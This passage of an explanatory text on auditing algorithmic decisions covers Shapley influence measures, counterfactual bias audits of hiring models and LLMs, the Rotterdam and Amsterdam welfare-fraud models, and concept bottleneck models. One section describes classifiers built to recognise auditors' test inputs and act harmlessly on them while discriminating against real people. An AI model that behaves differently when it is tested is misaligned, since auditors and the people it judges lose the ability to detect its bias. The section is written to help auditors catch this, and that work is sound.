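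The shares come out differently for an applicant with high income and low savings:

| | High income, high savings | High income, low savings |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals after replacing income | 0% | 50% |
| Refusals after replacing savings | 0% | 0% |
| Refusals after replacing both | 25% | 25% |
| Income's Shapley share | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Savings' Shapley share | 0.125 | −0.125 |

The second applicant's savings have a negative share because they count against approval. Once income is removed, replacing the savings with a random draw can only raise the chance of approval.

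In both columns the shares add up to 0.25, the effect of replacing every input. An input that never has any effect gets a share of zero. Datta and colleagues favour the Shapley value because it is the only measure that gives equal shares to inputs that always have the same effect, adds up to the total, and never gives an input a smaller share in a case where its effects are consistently larger. But they accept that other ways of averaging are reasonable, and that choosing one involves a value judgement. With 40 inputs there are more than a trillion sets, so analysts estimate the shares from a random sample of orders.

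Shapley shares can correct a wrong guess about the reason for a decision. One model classed a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as low-income even though he had $14,344 in capital gains, and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 were in the low-income group. His marital status, position in the household and education had the largest shares, though he might have suspected his ethnicity or country of origin.

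The shares are less useful to someone who wants to know what to change. The first applicant can't tell from a share of 0.125 each for income and savings that losing either one would be harmless. The rows above the shares show this, and a lender that explains its decisions should keep those results too.

### Swapping protected attributes in single decisions

An auditor looking for discrimination can replace an attribute with one chosen value instead of random draws. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes an audit that sets each applicant's protected attributes and their listed proxies to the advantaged group's values, scores the application again, and flags the decision if the result changes. This takes two queries per decision, so the lender could audit a year's 10,000 applications with 20,000 queries.

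Barach had no access to a commercial hiring system, so Barach used a logistic regression trained on the Adult data and counted a predicted income above $50,000 as success. Switching everyone to the supposedly advantaged values for sex, race and an indicator for being over forty flipped 8.0% of decisions, but only 0.9% of all decisions changed from rejection to success. Surprisingly, the rest changed from success to rejection, which can happen in a logistic regression only if at least one of those values lowers the score. An auditor should therefore check whether each swap raises or lowers the score before counting who was harmed.

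Reversing every flagged decision raised women's success rate from 0.078 to 0.449 of men's, still below the 0.8 that US regulators use as a rule of thumb for adverse impact (the four-fifths rule). The swap did not change education or working hours because Barach classed them as merit, but both correlate with sex and accounted for part of the gap. The swap will also miss any other proxy that the auditor fails to list.

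Barach reports that the size of the score change identifies biased decisions with an AUC of 0.963. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a decision counts as biased if the same swap flipped it. The explanations are also incomplete. One rejected applicant's score rose about 38 points after the swap, from 28.1 to 66.3, but the sex, age and race items in the explanation add up to only 21.5. Those items came from a separate, simpler model fitted to the scores. The lender can trust the total change more than the breakdown because the total comes from the system itself.

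### Paired résumés for language models

A résumé has no column for race or sex, so auditors of language models write two versions of the same document. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications. The candidates in each pair differed only in name, with one name typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. The 13 later models showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names.

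These averages can hide how often a name changes the decision. GPT-5.4-mini had no detectable gap, yet the two candidates got different answers in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4%. The candidate with the White name did better in 871 of those pairs and the candidate with the Black name in 904, so the differences almost cancelled out. Gemma-4-31B had a clear gap of 0.67 points in favour of Black names but gave different answers in only 2.3% of pairs. An auditor who reported only the gap would rank GPT-5.4-mini as the better model, although the choice of name changed its answer about three times as often.

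Some of those changes may have nothing to do with race. Names differ in other ways too, and a language model may give different answers to the same request. The auditor can estimate how often decisions change for these other reasons by sending some applications twice unchanged and by swapping one White name for another.

The result also depends on which decision the auditor studies. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini offered interviews to women 1.85 percentage points more often than to men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked the same model to estimate salaries. Acting as an ordinary recruiter, it gave the male versions $899 more on average. Across five models and two recruiter roles, male versions always got the higher average estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

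Part of that gap came from the words used to describe the candidates. The male and female versions had the same work history, education and skills but differed in name, title and pronouns, and also in descriptions such as "technical" for men and "understanding" for women. Keita and colleagues ran a further experiment on 300 résumés in which they varied the two kinds of cue separately. The male descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name, title and pronouns detectably raised it in four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. An auditor who changes several things at once cannot tell how much each one contributed to the result.

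Models may also respond differently to bare test prompts than to real ones. Keita and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompts contained realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black and female candidates.

Sometimes the design of a test makes models appear biased. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine models pairs of résumés written for jobs in Sydney. When the models had to pick a winner, they appeared to select minority candidates at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates. But the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first, and tended to prefer résumés with an additional section. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of pairs, and the apparent bias disappeared.

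In the same experiment, the models could infer a candidate's background from proxies but made almost no use of it in their scores. The résumés omitted names and nationalities and listed identical languages, yet the models inferred background correctly about 76% of the time from descriptions of community work and interests. When they scored each résumé separately, the common effect of background was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

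### Applicants who could not exist

Breaking correlations makes replacement informative, but it also produces impossible cases. If the analyst gives a randomly drawn rent of £2,400 to an applicant who earns £1,500, the model has to score an application unlike anything in its training data, and the score may reveal little about how it treats real people. *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick, 2017) gives the example of a model of medical records that might have to classify pregnant men.

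Swaps of protected attributes have the same problem. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, found that their version of a German credit dataset contained no single women borrowing to buy a car. A system that approves single people who want a car loan would therefore make the same decisions about everyone in the data as one that approves single men who want a car loan. But changing such an applicant's sex would flip only the second system's decision. Sonna and Grastien prove that two such systems are always possible when an input can act as a proxy. They conclude that the usual swap test is inadequate, and would also count a decision as biased if every sufficient reason for it either names the protected attribute or applies to only one group.

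The analyst could avoid impossible cases by comparing only real records. Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015), in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, did this by counting how often two records that differed in a single input had different outcomes. Such pairs are rare in most datasets, and Sliwinski and colleagues point out that the measure can then give zero influence to inputs that matter. Their alternative compares each person with all the others in the data and needs no queries. But without queries it can't separate the effect of sex from that of strength, as QII does for the moving company.

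A workable compromise is to replace closely linked inputs together. The analyst takes income, rent and debt repayments from the same randomly chosen applicant, so that the three figures are consistent with each other. This measures the influence of household finances as a whole. Splitting that influence further would again require combinations that rarely occur, and the lender should say so instead of publishing a separate figure for rent.

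### Choosing the comparison group

Influence figures also depend on where the replacement values come from. In the earlier example, half of applicants had high income and half had high savings. Suppose the analyst instead draws values from applicants under 25, of whom only 10% have high income and 10% have high savings. Replacing both inputs now leads to refusal 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), and each input's Shapley share rises from 0.125 to 0.405, even though the applicant and the approval rule are the same.

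Both figures are correct, but one compares the applicant with everyone who applied and the other with young applicants. A refused applicant who asks why other people got loans probably needs a comparison with approved applicants. The lender should choose the comparison group before seeing the results and publish that choice with the results.

A company that chooses the comparison sample for an outside audit can pick one that hides the problem. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, showed that a carefully selected sample could cut the measured importance of a sensitive input by up to 90% and still pass statistical checks for tampering. The auditor should instead draw the sample from the full records.

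### Models built to mislead explanation tools

A dishonest company can also alter the model. Many auditors use SHAP, which estimates Shapley shares, or LIME, which fits a simple model to the system's answers on slightly altered copies of one case. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that discriminated against real people but gave harmless answers to the tools' artificial test cases. The classifiers could detect these cases because they looked unlike real records.

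Researchers have since used this deception to test new methods. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the original experiment on the COMPAS reoffending data and found combinations of LIME and SHAP that detected the hidden bias substantially better than either tool alone. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) tests a different explanation method against models designed to fool SHAP and LIME, using the same three datasets as Slack and colleagues. A method that detects the 2019 deception could still miss a later one, because a company that knows which method an auditor will use can design its model to evade that method.

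The deception worked only when the classifier could tell test cases from real ones. When Slack and colleagues made it worse at telling them apart, race reappeared as the most important input. Realistic replacements therefore make an audit harder to detect, as well as avoiding impossible applicants. The auditor can also rerun a sample of past applications unchanged and compare the results with the decisions in the lender's logs. A mismatch would suggest that the model under audit is not the one that made those decisions.

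## Two welfare-fraud systems examined: Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Outsiders rarely get to test a government's own model, but journalists have audited two that Dutch cities used on real people. Rotterdam's model ranked existing welfare recipients by their risk of having broken the rules. Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, picked out new applications for investigation, and the city designed it to avoid the discrimination that had discredited earlier Dutch systems. In both cities, a high score could lead to an investigation, in which officials may demand bank statements or visit someone's home.

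### How Rotterdam ranked its welfare recipients

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. Between 2017 and 2021, the city used a model, first built by the consulting firm Accenture, to give each of them a score between 0 and 1, and it typically investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports, the investigative newsroom that led the audit, describes the model as a set of 500 decision trees. Each tree is a series of up to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is a woman, and ends in a number. The model combines the 500 numbers into the score. Because the later questions depend on the earlier answers, being a woman can raise one person's score and lower another's.

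The model had 315 inputs. About 20 concerned language, and 54 were caseworkers' subjective assessments, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED. One input came from a box for general comments, but it recorded only whether the caseworker had written anything. A note that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as a note praising their ambition.

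### Getting the model and testing it

Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how journalists made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. It also gave them the list of inputs, its performance evaluations and its handbook for data scientists. Later, when a court case looked possible, it gave them the model itself. The city refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts of each input instead. But it accidentally included the underlying records, without names or postcodes, in the same file.

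The journalists used the model and the records to run two kinds of test. In the simple test, they scored the real records and compared groups, counting anyone in the top 10% of scores as high-risk. In the controlled test, they made two copies of the records, set everyone to "man" in one and "woman" in the other, and scored both. They found more than 130 rules linking the inputs (for example, a parent must have at least one child) and changed linked inputs together. Some of the resulting records still described unlikely people, such as a parent over 60 with a young child.

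The two tests gave noticeably different results:

| Characteristic | Real records | Only that characteristic changed |
|---|---|---|
| Being a parent | Almost 1.7 times the expected share of high scores | 1.09 times, for one child |
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher than men's | Almost 0.02 higher |
| Not having passed the Dutch requirement | Almost twice as likely to be high-risk | More than 1.5 times as likely |

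Most of the gap for parents came from other inputs that tend to go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Women's other characteristics, by contrast, lowered their scores and hid part of the penalty for being a woman, so an auditor who saw only the real scores would have underestimated that penalty. When the journalists changed all the inputs on Dutch proficiency at once, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be rated high-risk as people with good Dutch. Age mattered most, and changing it alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher.

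The journalists also turned one typical recipient into another, one change at a time. They started with a 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, who ranked 16,815th out of 30,000. Anyone above 27,000 was likely to face investigation. Changing the sex to female raised the rank by 4,542 places, two children added 2,134, a long relationship that had ended added 3,267, and trouble paying bills added 1,959, for a final rank of 28,717. The ranks are approximate because the journalists had to simulate the 30,000 scores from an average and a spread supplied by the city. The size of each step also depends on the order of the changes, a problem that Shapley values avoid.

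### Rotterdam's training data and accuracy

The training data covered 12,707 people the city had previously investigated. About half of them had broken a rule, compared with around 21% of recipients investigated at random. The other cases came from anonymous tips and from themed checks, such as one on all the men in a particular area. Mixing these sources can create false patterns. If tips uncover more violations than themed checks do, and more of the women in the data were there because of a tip, the model will learn that women break the rules more often. The label also didn't distinguish deliberate fraud from an honest mistake on a form.

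The data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have included about 880. The model was therefore based on very little evidence about young people, yet it gave the most weight to age and its highest scores to young people.

The city's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If that refers to the share of investigations that find a violation, 1,000 investigations would uncover about 315 violations instead of 210, and 685 people would be investigated without any violation being found. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance curve for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems slightly too harsh, but the model performed poorly given that it used 315 inputs about people's private lives.

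The journalists established that the model penalised women and people with poor Dutch. They could not determine whether those groups had broken the rules more often or whether the model was wrong about them more often, because the city declined to release the outcomes of the investigations.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had changed the selection of inputs four times but could not get rid of the bias, so it suspended the model in 2021. The system was therefore already out of use by the time of the journalists' 2023 findings, though some later accounts credit those findings with stopping it. The code included a script to test whether the model flagged some groups too often. The city never ran that script but says it ran similar checks.

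### What a reviewer could have learned from Rotterdam's list

A two-year investigation found these problems, but *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) argues that anyone with some knowledge of Dutch welfare history could have identified the biases from the list of inputs before the city used the model. The list included sex, number of children, a mother's age when her first child was born, the length of her relationship and the time since the city had told someone to learn Dutch. It included almost nothing on behaviour, and nothing on how much money a person received or whether they met the conditions for it.

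They are right that many of these inputs had no plausible connection to fraud, and a reviewer could have rejected them quickly. Their stronger claim, that the list identifies migrant mothers as the target, relies on what was learned later. The city's list rated the importance of sex at 9.9, on a scale where age was 100, but the rating would have been the same if the model had penalised men to the same degree instead. An input could also appear on the list without mattering much. Whether someone was single had little effect on their risk score, while the length of their relationship had a clear effect.

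Reviewers also disagree about what belongs on such a list. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) reports the advice of a committee that the Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit convened to review Rotterdam's inputs. The committee rejected sex, postcode, number of children, low literacy and assertiveness, and accepted missed appointments, type of household and age. Age was the most influential input, yet the training data included only 52 young people. The committee knew that the training data were unrepresentative but left data quality out of its advice, on the grounds that existing guidance covers it. It also judged the type of model too complex to explain to the people the model selected.

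### Smart Check's 15 inputs

Amsterdam's model had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, along with obvious proxies such as postcode. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input and sometimes from pairs of inputs. A person can plot each contribution as a curve and read off how much an applicant's assets, for example, added to the score. The model is similar to a traditional scorecard, except that an input's effect need not be a straight line.

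Smart Check flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to the *Researchworthiness* entry that the city submitted to the Algorithm Register, a government database, one employee then checked whether the flag was justified, another investigated, and a third decided on the benefit.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. As in Rotterdam, these differed from the cases the model would be used on. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7% of people in their normal work. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

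### Four ways to count the same errors

Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from handing over applicants' records, so the journalists wrote the tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and sent back only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as a first. It required some trust because the city could not reproduce its own split of the data into training and test cases, and some totals differed from those in its published bias report, though not enough to change the conclusions.

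These are the results for the original model, as Lighthouse Reports published them:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flags, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

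Non-Dutch applicants were worse off on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants were worse off on the last. The city decided to equalise wrong flags as a share of all applicants because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

That choice leaves other gaps between the groups. The table implies that investigators considered about 60% of non-Dutch applications worth investigating, against 47% of Dutch ones. Suppose the city had equalized wrong flags at 14% of all applicants in each group. Among people with nothing to investigate, the model would still have wrongly flagged 26% of Dutch applicants (14 out of 53) and 35% of non-Dutch applicants (14 out of 40). As long as the share of applications worth investigating differs between the groups, they can match on both measures only if the model makes no wrong flags. Those shares come from the subjective label, so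 they may partly reflect past caseworkers' prejudice.

### Bias before and after reweighting

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

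A reviewer who had only the list of 15 inputs would have found little to object to, and the model's curves would not have helped much. A curve might show that having several past addresses raises the score, but not how many migrants have them or whether investigators find anything wrong when they look.

The city also measured its caseworkers for bias in the same way, which is unusual. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

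To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Among investigation-worthy cases, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and the investigation-worthy label, which the model had been learning through other inputs. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

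The correction unintentionally widened the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and the correction widened that gap too. The city did not notice the effect on parents because its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

### What happened in the live pilot

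In mid-2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias came back in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Smart Check now had the same biases as the caseworkers, and nobody has convincingly explained why.

Some of the reversal could be due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 were wrongly flagged. A gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in seven.

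The model was also supposed to produce fewer investigations and find more problems per investigation. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly produced more investigations, while the chance of finding something barely changed. One likely cause is that the cut-off of 0.56 was too low, since a model trained on data in which more than half the cases deserve investigation tends to score ordinary applicants too high. The city could have dealt with this by raising the cut-off. However, the low cut-off does not explain the change in who was wrongly flagged.

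The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a different account. It reports that the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The bias result is believable with so few applications. The performance claim is harder to accept because it conflicts with totals that the city itself calculated for the journalists. A simultaneous check by caseworkers could have settled the question, but the sources disagree about whether there was one. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the old process, leaving nothing to compare it with.

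### Why Amsterdam stopped

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, ended the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, accepted that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination but had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte.

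Critics also objected to the project on grounds independent of the pilot's results. In March 2022, the Participation Council, a 15-member body that included welfare recipients, called for an end to the project. It argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that using age was discriminatory. The city removed age and some other inputs but carried on. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, argued that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women, or those in certain neighbourhoods, worse off without anyone noticing. The totals that Lighthouse Reports obtained cover one characteristic at a time, so they can't show whether this happened.

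The Algorithm Register now lists Smart Check as out of use. But the entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the city's pre-pilot claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and assesses applications better than staff do.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, has pointed out that by stopping it, Amsterdam also chose to return to caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

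## Splitting a system into parts that can be checked separately

Rotterdam's model turned 315 inputs into one score, with no intermediate outputs that a caseworker could have checked. A developer can avoid this by building a system from modules, which means choosing where to divide the system, defining what passes between the modules, testing each module alone and recording the intermediate outputs. When a decision is wrong, an analyst can then replace one module's output with the correct one and see whether the decision changes.

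### Where to cut and what to pass on

Splitting a system into two modules helps only if a person can understand what one passes to the other, and ideally could have produced it themselves. A clerk with an applicant's payslips and bank statements can work out disposable income, so the lender can compare the income module's figure with the clerk's. Nobody could do that for a "resilience factor" of 0.73. It also makes sense to separate parts that change for different reasons. If a bank changes the format of its statements, the lender should have to adapt only the income module.

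Each value needs a strict definition. If applicants enter their income after rent and the income module is designed to take income before rent, the module will subtract the rent a second time, as it did for the applicant who scored 57. A definition such as "pounds per month, after tax, before rent and debt repayments, averaged over the last three months" leaves much less room for that mistake.

The lender then tests each module on inputs it knows to be correct. For every real decision, it saves each module's output and version. These records matter even more in chains of language-model calls, because rerunning a step may give a different answer.

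### Reading eye scans in two stages

The best-known example of this design comes from the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that reads three-dimensional scans of the retina and recommends how urgently the patient should be treated. One network turns the scan into a map that assigns each point to one of 15 classes, covering healthy tissue, signs of disease and image faults. A separate network receives only the map and recommends one of four referrals, from urgent to observation only.

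The researchers trained the mapping network on 877 scans that people had labelled by hand, usually about 3 of the 128 slices in each, and the referral network on the maps of 14,884 scans with known referral decisions. They then tested the whole system on 997 other patients, using later medical records to establish the right referral. It was wrong for 55 (5.5%). The best two of eight human experts were wrong 6.7% and 6.8% of the time when they saw only the scan, though several came close to the system when they also had a photograph of the eye and the patient's notes. A single network that went straight from scan to referral was also wrong 5.5% of the time, so splitting the system did not make it less accurate.

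The split helped the researchers find the cause of errors when they tried a scanner from another manufacturer. The error rate on 116 patients rose to 46.6%, and the maps showed that the mapping network had mistaken the unfamiliar look of the new images for extra layers of retina. The problem could also be detected without knowing the right answer, because the system's five copies of the mapping network, which normally agree wherever the image is clear, drew very different maps of the new scans.

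To fix this, the researchers labelled 152 scans from the new machine and retrained only the mapping network. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 patients out of 116. With so few patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, but it is clearly far below 46.6%. They needed no new scans with known referral decisions, because the referral network had already learned what diseases look like on a map, and the new machine's maps now looked like the ones it had learned from. On a small set of 61 scans from a third manufacturer, labelling six more scans reduced the error rate from 16.4% to 9.8%.

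The map allows only one label per point. De Fauw and colleagues point out that the design may not work for diagnoses that depend on something the map leaves out, such as how inflamed a tissue is. Every modular system has this limit, which is the main cause of the problems described below.

### Tracing errors by substitution

Suppose the lender wants to know why it refused the applicant who scored 57. An analyst replaces the income module's £150 with the correct £850, changes nothing else and reruns the scoring module. The score rises to 66, so the income error caused the refusal. If the score had risen only to 58, the lender would have refused the applicant even with the correct figure.

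The same method can show which module is most worth improving. Suppose the income module is right for 95% of applications, and the scoring module makes the right decision 90% of the time when it receives the correct income figure. For simplicity, assume that any wrong income figure leads to a wrong decision, and ignore the third module. The system is then right 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of the time.

| Improvement | Right decisions | Gain in percentage points |
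|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | – |
| Perfect income module | 90% | 4.5 |
| Perfect scoring module | 95% | 9.5 |
| Both | 100% | 14.5 |

The two separate gains add up to 14 points, not 14.5. The missing half point comes from applications on which both modules would fail (0.05 × 0.10), which the lender gets right only if it fixes both.

The lender has to test the scoring module with correct incomes to get the 90% figure. If it measured the module in the running system, it would find only 85.5% of decisions right and would blame the scoring module for the income module's mistakes.

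*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) traced errors in a system that wrote captions for photographs. A detector listed words for what was in the picture, a language model turned the words into 500 possible captions without access to the picture, and a ranker chose the best one. The researchers paid online workers to correct each module's output for 1,000 photographs, reran the system and asked workers to judge the new captions.

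| Module corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had wrongly expected improvements to the detector to help more than improvements to the ranker. The full set of corrections cost $1,850, much less than months of work on the wrong module would cost.

Correcting a module sometimes made the captions worse. In one photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When workers removed that word, the language model, which assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses, produced a caption about a person instead. Correcting only the detector's list of activities reduced the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. Later modules may have adapted to an earlier module's mistakes, so the lender should rerun the whole system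 after every repair, even when the repaired module is obviously better.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model passes on a short list of named concepts instead of a detailed map like the retinal system's, and it bases its decision on those concepts alone. The idea is older, but Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to turn almost any neural network into one by resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept, then training each unit to match human labels for that concept.

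They tried this on two tasks. One model graded arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The other identified 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

A user can correct a concept that the model gets wrong. For example, a radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a fault in the image for a bone spur can enter the right value, and the model recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's values with the true ones from their data. Correcting only two concepts reduced the typical error in the arthritis grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. For birds, they had to correct several groups of attributes before accuracy rose much. These results are somewhat optimistic because the simulated users never made mistakes.

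How well corrections work depends on how the developers trained the model. In independent training, the part that makes the decision learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, it learns from the concepts that the finished first part predicts. In joint training, both parts learn together, and the training process minimises

error in the decision + λ × error in the concepts

where λ is a number the developers choose. With a small λ, the concepts may drift away from their names as long as the decisions improve. In the knee task, a joint model with λ = 0.01 did slightly worse after the researchers replaced its concepts with the true ones. A radiologist who corrected that model would have made its grades less accurate. Independent training gave the best grades once all ten concepts were correct, but slightly worse grades when nobody corrected anything.

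### Concept leakage

Concept leakage causes the joint model to do badly when it is given the correct concept values. Suppose one part of a model passes the probability of a bone spur to the rest. A radiologist would read 0.91 and 0.94 as the same answer, but the rest of the model can treat them differently, and joint training rewards any use of that difference that improves the decision.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. During training, the model may learn to encode signs of spread in its value for tumour grade. A doctor who then corrects the grade also erases the information about spread, and the recommendation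 changes for a reason unrelated to the grade.

They identify four causes of leakage: an incomplete list of concepts, too little weight on the concepts in training, concept values that can hold too much information, and a final stage whose form does not suit the task. Their safest design trains the two parts independently and passes on only a yes or no for each concept. This prevents leakage because the first part is trained without information about the final decision, and a yes or no can't carry extra information.

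As early as 2021, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* reported that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images. But leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't make the model perform worse, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. It gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the team helps it predict that a person is male.

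### Testing for leakage

The simplest test for leakage compares a model's accuracy with the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the model's accuracy minus this maximum. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. One of its datasets, PartImageNet, has photographs of 158 classes of object but labels for only 40 parts. A classifier given the true yes-or-no answers for all 40 parts identified the class only about 12% of the time. An ordinary concept bottleneck model that passed on probabilities instead identified the class 71% of the time, and 99% of its answers about the parts were correct. A reviewer who checked only the answers about parts would have found almost nothing wrong, even though those answers could not account for most of the model's accuracy.

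Often nobody knows the best achievable accuracy, and other tests avoid the need for it:

- The analyst shuffles the concept labels among the training examples and retrains the model. If it still predicts well, it is using something other than the concepts.
- The analyst replaces the model's concepts with the true ones. If accuracy drops, the model was relying on information outside the concept values.
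- The analyst tries to predict the outcome using only the concepts that should matter least, once with their true values and once with the model's values. If the model's values predict better, they contain something extra.

The first two tests come from *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which found strong leakage in a popular type of model that needs no human concept labels. The third comes from the paper with the basketball example.

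Parisini and colleagues instead calculate a score for each concept:

leakage = (share of uncertainty about the outcome that the model's value removes) − (share that the true value removes)

If the difference is negative, they count it as zero. Suppose that knowing whether a patient really has a bone spur removes 20% of the uncertainty about the arthritis grade, and the model's bone-spur value removes 35%. The leakage is then 0.15. A second score measures how much more information the model's concept values contain about each other than the true values do. Parisini and colleagues found that the two scores strongly predict how well models respond to corrections.

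However, a design can score low even when its decisions do not depend on the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated the score for four designs. Three scored between 0.05 and 0.11. The fourth scored 0.002, but only because it predicted the outcome from the image without using its concepts. An analyst should therefore also change some concepts and check that the decision changes.

A model can also identify a concept correctly for the wrong reason. If it recognises a wheel from the road, for example, it will probably fail when the car is in a showroom. Alshami and colleagues estimated how much of the evidence for each concept came from the right part of the picture. It was between 26% and 40% for birds, but only 6% or 7% for small parts of everyday objects. Another way of locating the evidence gave figures of up to 68% for birds, but still less than 10% for the small parts.

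To run a simple version of these tests, the lender can have a clerk work out the disposable income of 200 applicants by hand and an analyst rerun the scoring module with the clerk's figures. If the decisions get worse, the scoring module was using information other than disposable income in the income module's figures. The analyst can then check whether the differences between the two sets of figures predict where applicants live. Rounding the income to the nearest £50 before passing it on would remove much of any hidden signal while losing almost nothing that a loan officer cares about.

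### Is some leakage acceptable?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model can't reliably recognise reptiles if its list omits "scales", and preventing leakage then only makes it less accurate. A model without leakage also can't fully explain its decisions when concepts are missing, since the listed concepts don't fully determine the right answer. The paper also shows that corrections can still work in a leaky model if its training penalises wrong decisions made with fully corrected concepts, and it calls this kind of leakage "benign".

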